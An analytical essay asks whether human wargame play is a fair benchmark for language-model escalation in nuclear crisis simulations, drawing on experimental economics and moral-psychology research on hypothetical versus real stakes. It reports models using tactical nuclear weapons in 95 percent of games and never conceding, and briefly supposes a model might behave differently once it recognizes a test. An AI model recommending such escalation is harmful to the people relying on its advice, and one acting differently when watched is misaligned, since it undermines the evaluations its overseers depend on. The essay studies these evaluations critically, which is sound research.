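# Hypothetical stakes and human wargame play as a yardstick for language-model escalation

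## The problem of judging models by how people play

Researchers have begun to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play national leaders in simulated military crises. The models escalate a lot. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three of them against one another in 21 nuclear crises, and tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay for general readers, Payne (2026) called the results "sobering" and found it alarming that no model ever made a concession.

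No people played in Payne's tournament, so any comparison with human behavior has to come from elsewhere. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards", which compares the models with leaders in real crises. New Scientist, whose report Slashdot excerpted in *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, wrote that the models lacked "the same reservations humans have" in simulated crises, which reads more like a comparison with human players. Players know that their decisions can't kill anyone, whereas a real leader's could kill millions. If people behave differently in those two positions, a model could look reckless beside leaders and ordinary beside players, or the reverse.

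The question has some practical weight even though nobody is giving models launch authority. Payne made this point himself, according to Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), when he said that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. The important comparison is between a model's advice in a real crisis and the judgment of the people receiving it.

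### Wargames, crises and escalation

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), which argues for wargames as a research method, defines the term more narrowly. In the definition that *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022) quotes from it, a wargame must have human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. This excludes computer models of combat, field exercises with actual troops, opinion surveys and, taken literally, matches between two language models. Schneider later told the Hoover Institution, where she was building an archive of old games, that this "beautiful academic definition" did not fit what people had historically called wargames, a looser usage that also covers matches between models.

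The "outcomes" in the academic definition occur only inside the game. A player who orders a strike may see the other side strike back on the next turn, but neither strike causes any real destruction.

A crisis simulation is a wargame that opens with a standoff, which the players may settle, prolong or turn into a war. For example, Schneider's international crisis war game, which the Hoover Institution hosted, examines how conflict in cyberspace affects the risk of nuclear war. Other wargames are closer to board games. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL, an online game in which three players control made-up countries on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they compete for points by building towns, gathering resources and holding territory, and two of the three have nuclear weapons. Policy analysts also use wargames. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in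 Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants drew on a wargame they had played to discuss which American choices would discourage a nuclear-armed enemy from escalating.

Escalation is a move to a more intense or more dangerous form of conflict. The research organization RAND adds that the move has to cross a threshold that at least one of the parties considers significant. Thresholds therefore depend partly on perception, and a state can cross one without meaning to. RAND calls escalation inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't realize that its enemy will see the act as escalatory, and accidental when, for example, a crew bombs the wrong target. Anyone who counts escalation has to choose a threshold first. Nuclear use is a popular choice because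 nobody disputes that it is a threshold, but the result still depends on which nuclear act is counted. Payne's figure is 95 percent for tactical use and 76 percent for threats of strategic nuclear attack.

### Why games stand in for missing wars

Researchers turn to games because the wars they want to understand have not happened. Crises are common, and HCSS's *Back to the Brink* reports more than 450 since the First World War, 45 percent of which involved no violence. But no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and no two nuclear-armed great powers have fought the kind of war that the simulations depict. Reddie and Goldblum open their article with Michael Quinlan's remark that we have "no empirical data beyond 1945" on how events might unfold after nuclear use. Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, thinks wargames should not be a first resort, since they are expensive to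 run and their lessons are hard to apply to the real world. They are worth using on questions where real data are scarce.

The same scarcity makes the games hard to check. Reddie and Goldblum say that one would ideally validate a new method against the empirical record, but that here there is hardly any record to use, so they compared their game with a survey experiment instead. This is a sensible way to learn about the two methods, but a survey respondent is in no more danger than a player, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that either resembles how a cabinet decides during a crisis. Tecott writes that when a scenario's stakes are destroyed cities and millions of deaths, it is "still a leap" to conclude that players would think and act as policymakers do under such stress.

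PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer from the Hoover Institution, offers one reply, which is that wargames show how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a conflict. Tecott is not fully persuaded, arguing that if a game identifies the causes of a behavior, it should also improve predictions of that behavior, at least probabilistically. Whoever is right about wargames in general, someone who uses human play to judge a model cannot rely on the explainer's view, because they need the human result as a number that is meaningful outside the game.

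### Stakes, levels and treatment effects

Experimental economists have argued about a similar problem for decades, and their terms are useful here. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, says that a person faces real stakes when their choices lead to actual payoffs or consequences, and hypothetical stakes otherwise. A shopper faces real stakes when buying a jar of honey and hypothetical stakes when telling an interviewer what they would pay for it. Hypothetical bias is the difference in measured behavior between the two conditions. If shoppers say they would pay $7 on average but actually pay $5, the hypothetical bias is $2.

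Those dollar amounts are levels. A level is how much of a behavior occurs, such as the average price people will pay or the share of teams that use nuclear weapons. A treatment effect is how much the behavior changes when the researcher changes one feature of the situation. In Fitzgerald's example, the treatment effect is the extra amount people will pay for a food product because it has a sustainability label.

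Hypothetical stakes can distort an average outcome without distorting a treatment effect, and vice versa. Suppose a label raises what shoppers really pay for the honey from $5 to $6, and what they say they would pay from $7 to $8. Both hypothetical prices are $2 too high, but the estimated effect of the label is exactly right. Now suppose shoppers say they would pay $5 for the plain jar, which is accurate, but $8 for the labeled jar, when they would really pay $6. A researcher who tested only the plain jar would find no hypothetical bias, and would then estimate the label's effect at $3 when it is really $1. Fitzgerald shows that the bias in an average outcome has no general relationship with the bias in a treatment effect, so evidence about one can't settle the other.

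Much of the best wargame research concerns treatment effects. Lin-Greenberg, for instance, ran games with military audiences and found that deploying drones led to less escalation than deploying manned aircraft (MIT Political Science, *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT*). That finding could hold in the real world even if the players were far more aggressive or timid than officers in an actual confrontation, as long as the difference was the same for both kinds of aircraft.

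SIGNAL gives both a treatment effect and an overall level of nuclear use. Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones, make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games the two nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored weapons. The odds of nuclear use were 2 percent higher with tailored weapons, a difference well within chance. In the survey experiment, the same change did produce a statistically significant increase, so treatment effects can differ even between two settings with hypothetical stakes. The level gets much less attention in the article, but the regression coefficients imply that people used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games, with or without tailored weapons.

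That rate shouldn't be read as the human rate of nuclear use, because SIGNAL is an abstract contest for points, many of its players came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and in roughly one game in ten the only nuclear use came in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that people in games have strong reservations about nuclear weapons. The claim that a model escalates too much is about the level of escalation, so a wargame could get every treatment effect right and still be a bad yardstick for that claim.

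### The game gap and the two stakes shifts

Four quantities make the comparison clearer. Each is a level of escalation, such as the probability of using nuclear weapons, for the same situation and threshold.

| | In a game | In a real crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mg | Mr |
| Human | Hg | Hr |

For a model that only gives advice, Mr is the level of escalation it would recommend. The quantity that people care about is Mr − Hr, the model's excess over humans when the crisis is real. (An excess of zero would not make a model safe, of course. It would make it as dangerous as the leaders.)

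Each real level equals the game level plus whatever changes when the situation becomes real:

Mr = Mg + (Mr − Mg)

Hr = Hg + (Hr − Hg)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

**Mr − Hr = (Mg − Hg) + (Mr − Mg) − (Hr − Hg)**

Mg − Hg is the game gap, the difference between the model and people when both are playing. Mr − Mg is the model's stakes shift, and Hr − Hg is the human stakes shift. The real excess is therefore the game gap plus the model's stakes shift minus the human stakes shift. The human stakes shift is hypothetical bias with the opposite sign, because economists usually subtract the real result from the hypothetical one. This equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any values and doesn't depend on a theory of war or of AI.

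Researchers can measure the game gap by running a model through a scenario as often as they like and recruiting people to play the same scenario. Hg will depend on whom they recruit and how they build the game, so any game gap is relative to a particular group playing a particular game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the first political-military games at RAND in the 1950s, describes mathematicians who were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists who held back.

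The human stakes shift is much harder to estimate. Nobody can randomly assign presidents to real and imaginary crises, and no historical crisis matches a game scenario closely enough to supply Hr. The absence of nuclear use in great-power crises since 1945 offers a rough hint. Payne warns that this may reflect survivorship bias, since we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use. That seems more convincing for all-out war than for a limited battlefield strike, which people would probably have survived to record. But few crises came near nuclear use, and luck could explain much of the record.

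For the model's stakes shift, there is no Mr to observe, because no government is known to have let a language model decide a nuclear crisis. It is also unclear what would count as real stakes for a model. Zhao, a Princeton researcher, suggested in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". If so, the shift might be close to zero. It might also be large, if a model recognizes that it is being tested and plays accordingly. Researchers can vary how real a scenario looks to a model, which provides some evidence about the shift but doesn't measure it.

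The identity also shows when each of the usual comparisons is accurate. Comparing a model's play with the historical record gives Mg − Hr, which equals the real excess only if the model would act the same way in a real crisis as in a game. Comparing it with human play gives Mg − Hg, which equals the real excess only if the two stakes shifts are equal, though they need not be zero. If real danger made leaders and models more cautious by the same amount, the comparison with players would be correct and the comparison with history would overstate the excess.

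If the model's stakes shift is zero and real leaders are more restrained than players, then Hr − Hg is negative, and subtracting it makes the real excess larger than the game gap. A model that played exactly like the people in a wargame would then be more escalatory than the leaders it advised, and even a model somewhat gentler than the players might be. Fear is the obvious reason to expect leaders to be more restrained. Payne thinks that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The RAND history also supports this, since it attributes the social scientists' restraint to a more realistic game that engaged their emotions, although the two groups also consisted of different people.

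But leaders in a real crisis also have more to lose by backing down than players do, since they could lose territory, an ally or office. If that pressure outweighs the fear of war, leaders are less restrained than players, so Hr − Hg is positive and the game gap overstates the real excess. A model that used nuclear weapons more often than human players could then be no more aggressive than real leaders, and one that matched the players would be more cautious than the leaders it advised.

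## Paid and unpaid choices in economics experiments

Economists can randomly assign whether a choice about a gamble, a carton of yogurt or a few euros to share with a stranger is real or hypothetical, which nobody can do with a crisis. They have run such experiments for decades, and much of what is known about hypothetical bias comes from them.

### Why economists pay their subjects

In 1931 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried to chart a person's preferences by asking them to choose between imaginary bundles of goods. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that people may not know what they would choose if the goods were real. Sincere answers could therefore give a tidy and plausible but false picture of their preferences. Fitzgerald credits this critique with a key role in persuading leading experimenters to attach real payoffs to choices, and by the end of the 1950s most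 experimental economists did so.

In 1976, Vernon Smith proposed the theory of "induced value", which holds that payments let the experimenter control what an outcome is worth to a subject. If a subject can redeem a token for $3, the experimenter knows what it is worth to her, regardless of how she feels about the token itself. Smith granted that unpaid role-play can work in simple tasks, such as when subjects are told to imagine that they are making a profit. But he warned, in a passage quoted in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), that the values it creates are likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs", and that people may soon have all the points they want. A wargame is this kind of role-play. Its story, teammates and opponent may hold a player's attention better than an imaginary profit does, but the player still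 cares about the country only because the role requires it.

Paying participants for their choices is now close to compulsory in experimental economics. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, describes economists' attachment to this practice as almost religious and argues for more flexibility. The journal *Experimental Economics* considers only experiments with incentives, although other leading economics journals have become more open to experiments with hypothetical stakes.

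To measure hypothetical bias, a researcher randomly assigns subjects to two groups and gives both the same task. In one group the choices have consequences, so a subject who agrees to buy a yogurt pays for it and takes it home. In the other group the choices have no consequences. Because assignment is random, the researcher can attribute a difference in average behavior to the stakes, apart from sampling error.

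### How large the bias is

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied how much subjects could earn. Most often, money made no difference to average performance. Fitzgerald looked at 36 studies from that review that compared hypothetical with real stakes. In 26 of them (72 percent), Fitzgerald found that hypothetical stakes shifted the central tendency, such as the mean, of at least one outcome.

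These two summaries are compatible. Some of the 74 studies compared low pay with high pay, and Camerer and Hogarth found that going from no pay to low pay makes a difference more often than going from low pay to high pay. Fitzgerald's criterion is also lenient, because a study with five outcomes counts if just one of them changed. Neither count comes from a representative sample. Camerer and Hogarth mostly used studies they already knew, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

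Real money can change what people do in an experiment in two ways. It can make them try harder, which helps with memory tests and dull clerical work. It can also displace some other goal, such as looking generous or bold. In dictator games, where one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, subjects usually kept substantially more when the money was real. In gambles, when real stakes changed anything, they nearly always made people more cautious. When Cummings, Harrison and Rutström asked people whether they would buy a juicer, chocolate or a calculator, 31 percent said yes but only 9 percent bought.

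This second effect is the main concern for wargames, and it could make players either more or less aggressive. They might escalate more than leaders would if people take more risks when nothing is at stake, but they might concede more if people are also nicer to strangers when no money is at stake. A player who wants to make a good impression could try to look tough or responsible, probably depending on who else is in the room.

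The best data are on purchases. Harrison and Rutström (2008) reviewed 35 studies of willingness to pay, the most that a person would give for something. According to Fitzgerald's summary, two studies found no difference between hypothetical and real choices, 16 found a statistically significant difference, and 17 found a difference that was not statistically significant.

Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary a lot, and much of the disagreement about whether it is large arises because some people report the median and others the mean. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, tested the common belief that people overstate values by a factor of two or three. They kept only studies that used the same method to elicit the hypothetical and the actual amount, which gave them 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio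 of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, but a few very high ratios, the largest about 25, raised the mean to 2.60. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11 across 462 comparisons from 87 studies.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the amount. Their model predicted almost no bias when people said they would pay $10, but when people said $32.50, it predicted that this was twice what they would actually pay. Part of this pattern may be mechanical, since groups that overstate a lot will therefore report large hypothetical amounts. The pattern is thus an uncertain basis for predicting the bias in wargames, where the imaginary stakes are millions of lives.

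Murphy and colleagues add that economists have no theory of hypothetical bias for predicting which factors should matter, and that the statistical evidence on those factors is inconsistent. For example, of the six earlier meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues compare, some found less bias for private goods than for public ones and one found more. If economists can't say which kind of good produces more bias, they can't supply a correction factor for wargame decisions about missiles.

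Researchers have some ways of reducing the gap between what people say they would spend and what they really spend. Penn and Hu pooled 132 studies and found that people said they would spend about twice what they did, according to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), an account from Ohio State University. "Cheap talk", which means telling subjects that people tend to overstate and asking them not to, reduced the gap by 41 percent. Asking subjects how certain they were of their answers reduced it by 99 percent, and stressing that honest answers were important and valuable reduced it by 95 percent. The last two figures look almost too good. The true gap may also be larger, because, as Hu pointed out, even the "real" spending took place in experiments, where people sometimes knew that someone was watching.

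Atozou and colleagues found a more modest benefit. The average ratio was 1.42 in comparisons that used such a technique and 2.52 in those that didn't, a reduction of just over 70 percent in the average overstatement. The two sets of comparisons may also differ in other ways.

A wargame designer could borrow all three techniques, but cheap talk works by telling people which way they are likely to err. Researchers can warn shoppers against overstating what they would pay because they have seen what other shoppers actually paid. Nobody knows whether to warn wargame players against being too aggressive or too timid. A wrong guess would make the bias worse, and the designer couldn't detect the mistake without a real outcome for comparison.

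### Scatter

Economists also pay subjects because they expect real stakes to make choices less erratic. Smith and Walker (1993) surveyed 31 studies and found that in nearly all of them, results clustered more tightly around the theoretical prediction when stakes were real. Camerer and Hogarth report that pay often reduced variation even when it did not change the average. In one of their examples, Fiorina and Plott had five-person committees choose a point on a plane, and each member earned more the closer the chosen point was to that member's favorite. Raising the reward from cents to dollars per unit of distance hardly changed the average outcome but greatly reduced the scatter.

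Scatter in players' choices can distort a comparison of averages when the behavior is rare, because the errors mostly push the rate up instead of canceling out. Suppose that 2 percent of leaders would launch a nuclear weapon in some situation, and that players would do the same, except that one in ten is bored and picks at random between launching and holding back. The launch rate in the game is then 6.8 percent, more than three times the real rate, though no player is more hostile. Boredom of this kind does occur in laboratories. When subjects repeatedly bet on which of two lights will come on, they often place some bets on the less likely light, and they do this less when the rewards rise. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people will accept some boredom if the experimenter pays them enough. A team that has to agree on each move would filter out some random launches, but perhaps not all.

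The evidence on scatter is weaker than the tally of 31 studies suggests. Fitzgerald notes that researchers measured it in different ways and usually gave no margin of error. He also found a counterexample in data from Fang and colleagues (2021), who had people choose whether to buy yogurt. Hypothetical stakes reduced the standard deviation, a measure of spread, by 16 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation depends entirely on the share of people who say yes, and it shrinks as that share approaches 100 percent. More people said yes under hypothetical stakes, which could explain the whole reduction, so the smaller spread doesn't show that they chose more carefully. Similarly, a model that launches nuclear weapons in 95 percent of its wargames will look more consistent than human players who launch in 73 percent, but the difference in spread adds no information beyond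 the two percentages.

### Recent null results

Several recent studies have found no detectable difference between choices with hypothetical and real stakes, and some of them seriously challenge the idea that hypothetical choices are unreliable.

Enke and colleagues (2023) tested very large rewards in Nairobi, using reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Participants first worked with no reward for correct answers. The researchers then randomly assigned them to repeat the tasks for either ordinary laboratory pay or the chance to earn more than a month's income. As Gneezy describes the results, people facing the very high stakes took about 40 percent longer to respond but did only slightly better or no better. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, reached a similar conclusion from 1,568 estimates in 44 economics studies. After they corrected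 for journals' and authors' preference for positive findings, the effect of pay on performance was about zero in field experiments. In laboratory experiments, it was a correlation of 0.07 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

These results are good evidence that payment alone doesn't correct people's reasoning errors. They are weak evidence about escalation, because most of the tasks had a standard of good performance and the experiments tested whether people would meet it. Someone may solve a logic puzzle equally well whether unpaid or offered a month's pay, and still treat an imaginary city differently from a real one.

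The studies by Brañas-Garza and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because two of them concern preferences, which have no correct answer. The 2021 study compared how many safe options people chose from a list of gambles, and the 2023 study compared how people traded money now against money later. Paid and hypothetical choices did not differ significantly in either study. The 2021 study also used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference lies within a margin the researcher considers too small to matter, and the difference lay within that margin. Most null results don't have this support. Fitzgerald points out that researchers often treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as negligible, when the experiment may just have been too small to detect it.

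Even a well-supported null result applies only to the stakes tested. In Holt and Laury's gambles, people became more cautious as real payoffs increased by a factor of up to 90 but hardly reacted to the same increase in imaginary payoffs, so paid and unpaid choices that match at small sums may not match at large ones.

One finding suggests that imagined stakes may sometimes work better than real ones. Gneezy and colleagues (2025) studied the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates the standard theory of rational choice under risk. They report that choices about large imaginary sums predicted how people would choose when a lot of money was at stake better than choices about small real sums did. Paying wargame players according to how well their country does would be the obvious way to make the stakes real, but it would give them something to lose that is unlike a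 war, and they might think about the bonus when they should be thinking about the cities at risk.

### Bias in a level and bias in a treatment effect

The evidence so far concerns levels, and Fitzgerald proves that such evidence can't settle whether treatment effects are biased. The same proof shows that evidence about bias in treatment effects can't settle whether levels are biased, which is the result that matters for judging models.

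Take an experiment that randomizes two things at once. Let D be 1 if a subject receives the treatment and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. Fitzgerald writes the outcome Y as

**Y = α + β1·D + β2·S + β3·(D × S) + error**

The treatment changes the average outcome by β1 when stakes are real (S = 0) and by β1 + β3 when they are hypothetical (S = 1). The bias in the treatment effect is the difference, β3. Statisticians call this an interaction because it measures how much the treatment effect depends on whether the stakes are real or hypothetical.

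For the bias in the level, hold the treatment fixed and change the stakes. Among untreated subjects, making the stakes hypothetical changes the outcome by β2. Among treated subjects it changes the outcome by β2 + β3. If a share p of the subjects receive the treatment, the average bias is

**bias in the level = β2 + p·β3**

A researcher can't calculate β3 from this sum alone. The sum is zero whenever β2 equals −p·β3, even if β3 is large. If β3 is zero, the treatment effect is correct regardless of β2. Most experiments on hypothetical bias have no treatment besides the stakes, so their data contain no information about β3. Even a researcher who knew β3 would still need β2 to learn anything about the level.

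Suppose a wargame designer wants to know whether leaders are more likely to strike first when the enemy puts its missiles on alert. Suppose also that we could compare what would happen in real crises with what happens in two different games in which half the teams face an alert.

| Share that strikes first | No alert | Alert | Average | Effect of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real crises | 10% | 30% | 20% | +20 points |
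| Game A | 25% | 15% | 20% | −10 points |
| Game B | 40% | 60% | 50% | +20 points |

In Game A, β2 is 15 points and β3 is −30, so the bias in the level is 15 + 0.5 × (−30) = 0. The average rate of first strikes is exactly right, but the designer would conclude that alerts deter attacks when they actually provoke them. In Game B, β2 is 30 and β3 is zero, so the designer would get the effect of the alert exactly right, but players strike two and a half times as often as leaders.

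If a language model plays Game B and strikes in 40 percent of its games, it looks more restrained than people, who strike in 50 percent. But if it would strike as often in a real crisis, it is twice as aggressive as the leaders. The designer's research on alerts, however good, would not reveal the mistake.

Game A also shows that a bias in a level can depend on the scenario, since its players are too aggressive without an alert and too timid with one. Their average bias is zero only for a particular mix of scenarios, and a designer who used more alerts would get a different number. There may therefore be a separate human stakes shift for each kind of situation rather than a single one for "escalation".

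### What Fitzgerald found in three experiments

To see whether the distinction matters in practice, Fitzgerald looked for experiments with public data that had randomized both the stakes and a treatment. He found few and reanalyzed three.

In the first, Ceccato and colleagues (2018) had people divide five euros with a stranger. They varied whether the money started in the subject's own envelope, so that sharing meant giving, or in the stranger's, so that keeping some meant taking. Fang and colleagues' yogurt experiment compared a virtual-reality supermarket with other ways of presenting the products. The third data set came from one of Enke and colleagues' tasks, which tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. Participants got a number from 0 to 100 made from digits of their birth year and phone number, said whether the answer to a factual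 question was above or below it, and then estimated the answer.

Fitzgerald's estimates are below, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate needs to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| Experiment | Treatment | Bias in the level | Bias in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing five euros (% given) | Giving rather than taking | +9.3 (2.6) | −9.5 (5.2) |
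| Buying yogurt (% buying) | Virtual-reality shop | +18.2 (4.0) | +4.9 (8.0) |
| Estimating a number (0–100) | Anchor one point higher | +6.0 (2.3) | +0.02 (0.07) |

In the sharing experiment, people gave away about nine percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary, but the effect of the "giving" frame was almost ten points lower than with real money. A researcher who assumed that hypothetical stakes inflate every result would have lowered the estimate of the frame's effect instead of raising it.

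That is a good illustration but not a secure finding. The estimate of −9.5 falls just short of twice its standard error, and the other two interactions are far from significant. In the yogurt experiment, Fitzgerald could not establish that the bias in the treatment effect differed from the bias in the level. In the anchoring experiment, the bias in the level is about 300 times the bias in the treatment effect, mainly because the treatment is a single point on a 100-point scale. Over the whole scale, the bias in the treatment effect would be about 2 points, with a standard error of about 7. The unpaid question also always came first, so question order could explain some of the difference in levels.

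All three level biases are significant but none of the interactions are, so the re-analyses don't show that hypothetical stakes often distort treatment effects. Three experiments chosen for their availability can't establish how common such distortion is, and interactions are hard to estimate precisely even in large samples. Fitzgerald's argument depends on the algebra, which would hold even if all three interactions had been exactly zero.

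Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024) studied whether offering a donation encourages people to get vaccinated. The offer significantly reduced people's stated willingness to be vaccinated but significantly increased actual vaccination. Stated willingness and actual vaccination were still strongly correlated, so an ordinary correlation check would have suggested that the survey answers were trustworthy.

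Gneezy is more relaxed about hypothetical stakes because he thinks real payoffs are more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. Hypothetical stakes may therefore be good enough for a question like whether fairness makes people more generous. The vaccination study is a counterexample, but he may well be right about most cases. For precise quantities, however, such as how much people give to charity, he says researchers need real and sufficiently high stakes. He and Fitzgerald don't disagree about this kind of number, which is what someone needs in order to call a model too aggressive.

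### Wargames and claims about levels

The claim that models escalate more than people compares overall rates of escalation, but most experimental wargames, including Lin-Greenberg's, SIGNAL and the International Crisis Wargame, are designed to estimate treatment effects. Their designers had no particular need to get the overall rate right, because anything that raises it equally in every condition cancels out when they subtract one condition from another.

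Wargame researchers may even have a reason to design scenarios that produce unrealistic rates of escalation. If no team ever escalates, there is nothing for a treatment to reduce, and a researcher would need a huge number of games to detect a small increase. A scenario in which a fair number of teams go to war is far more informative about causes. This design makes sense for studying causes, but it means that the share of teams that used nuclear weapons partly reflects how much tension the designer put into the scenario. Running a language model through the same scenario accounts for that tension, but not for the fact that the human players' stakes were hypothetical.

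One of Fitzgerald's examples resembles the comparison between models and people. Finocchiaro Castro and colleagues (2025) used hypothetical gambles to compare physicians with students, and concluded that physicians were less averse to financial risk. They partly justified the hypothetical stakes by citing the null result of Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Fitzgerald objects that the null result is about an average, while the conclusion is about a difference between groups. If hypothetical stakes affect physicians and students differently, the measured gap could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

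In wargames, models and people take the place of the physicians and students, and the measured gap is the game gap, the difference between their strike rates in the game. Its error as a measure of the model's real excess over leaders in a crisis is also an interaction, because it depends on whether real stakes change the two strike rates by different amounts. As a hypothetical example, if human players strike in 50 percent of games and a model strikes in 60 percent, the game gap is 10 points. If leaders would strike in 20 percent of real crises and the model wouldn't change its behavior, its real excess is 40 points. If the model's rate would fall by the same 30 points as people's, its real excess is 10 points, and the game gap is accurate even though both rates in the game are 30 points too high.

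## Real and imagined harm, punishment and risk in the laboratory

A leader in a crisis may have to decide whether to hurt people for some gain, whether to punish an opponent when doing so hurts both sides, and how much risk to take. Psychologists and economists have recreated these decisions on a small scale. They compare what people do when the consequences are real, or at least seem real, with what they do when the consequences are imaginary or slight, and the results are mixed.

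### Hurting someone for money

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave participants £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to a second volunteer. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock, and paying nothing meant the strongest one. Participants kept whatever was left, multiplied by a random number of up to ten, for a maximum of £200. They met the volunteer beforehand and felt a mild sample shock, and after each decision they watched a video of the volunteer's hand reacting. The volunteer was working with the researchers and the video was a recording, so only the money was real. The researchers excluded four people who doubted the setup.

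The 20 people who faced this choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and just 7 percent said they would keep any money. If leaders differ from wargame players in the same way, they are much more willing than players to hurt people when they have something to gain.

But the two groups answered slightly different questions. People in the laboratory could compromise in every round, whereas the written version asked people whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks. The average and spread of the written answers match what we would see if two people said they would keep the whole £20 and the other 24 said they would keep nothing. An all-or-nothing question makes the selfless answer easier to give, which could account for some of the gap.

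A follow-up in the same article suggests that the amount of detail accounts for much of the difference between imagined and real choices. FeldmanHall and her colleagues tested three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. One was a longer written description, and another took people through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the fullest version, participants also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, but they knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary, and they saw a blank screen instead of the video. People kept more money as the detail increased, and the 15 people in the fullest version kept about as much as those who played for real.

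The fullest version comes closest to changing only the stakes, so it is the fairer comparison. It showed no detectable hypothetical bias. The short description had removed the volunteer, the sample shock and the round-by-round format as well as the real money. But the fairer comparison was small. If answers varied as much in the imaginary group as in the real one, the data would be consistent with a true difference of about £3 in either direction.

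This is fairly good news for wargames, since an elaborate game is more like the fullest version than like a written question. But the people in that version had stakes that were easier to imagine, a £20 note and a shock like the one they had just felt. Wargame players have to imagine a nuclear strike without having experienced anything like it.

### Mice, meals and the greater good

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested a version with live mice. Each of 192 students saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a very painful but nonlethal shock from the five mice to the single mouse, and 84 percent pressed it. Of another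 83 students who read about the same situation, 66 percent said they would press the button. No mouse received a shock.

It isn't clear what this result implies about escalation. Pressing the button means harming a victim who would otherwise have been safe in order to spare a larger number. A leader who orders a limited strike to prevent a bigger attack reasons in the same way, so the result may mean that real stakes made people readier to escalate. But it could also mean that real stakes made people care more about total suffering, which in most crises would be a reason to hold back.

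The stakes may also not have seemed fully real to participants, who were on average 55 percent certain that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues found that skepticism made no difference to the results, and most participants reported feeling very uncomfortable. Still, someone who sees about an even chance that the mice are in danger faces stakes somewhere between real and hypothetical. The laboratory version also had a countdown and an experimenter in the room, so the stakes were not the only difference between the groups.

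In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford wonder whether the students were really fooled, since Milgram's obedience experiments, which used fake shocks, are now so famous. They also cite their own experiment (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014), which had the opposite result. It asked people whether to click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, would lose a meal. When the meals were real, 80 percent of British participants and 49 percent of Chinese participants clicked. In the hypothetical version, 91 and 73 percent said they would.

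In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) argue that the two experiments involve different kinds of harm. The mice were about to suffer pain in front of the participant, whereas the children would lose a benefit that the experiment had introduced, weeks later and on another continent. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by varying the kind of harm and the distance separately. It also leaves the analogy with war unclear, because a missile strike inflicts harm, as the shock machine appeared to do, but the person who orders it is usually as far from the victims as the participants were from the orphanage.

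Much of the published argument over the mouse study was about a separate question, whether a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what that person does. Bostyn and colleagues found that the answers predicted choices in the paper version but found no such link in the laboratory. Evans and Brandt pointed out that the difference between the two results was not itself statistically significant, and Bostyn and Roets conceded this.

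Later studies found that hypothetical choices had some predictive value. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether two volunteers or a third would receive a painful shock, this time a real one, and their answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. But Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay on the same research, calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that 301 people's choices about imaginary deaths helped predict their choices four to five years later about whether strangers would lose a $1 bonus.

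Such correlations show who is more likely to press the button, but not how many people will press it. If every leader were 20 percentage points more likely to strike in a crisis than in a game, the game would rank the leaders correctly but underestimate how likely each one was to strike.

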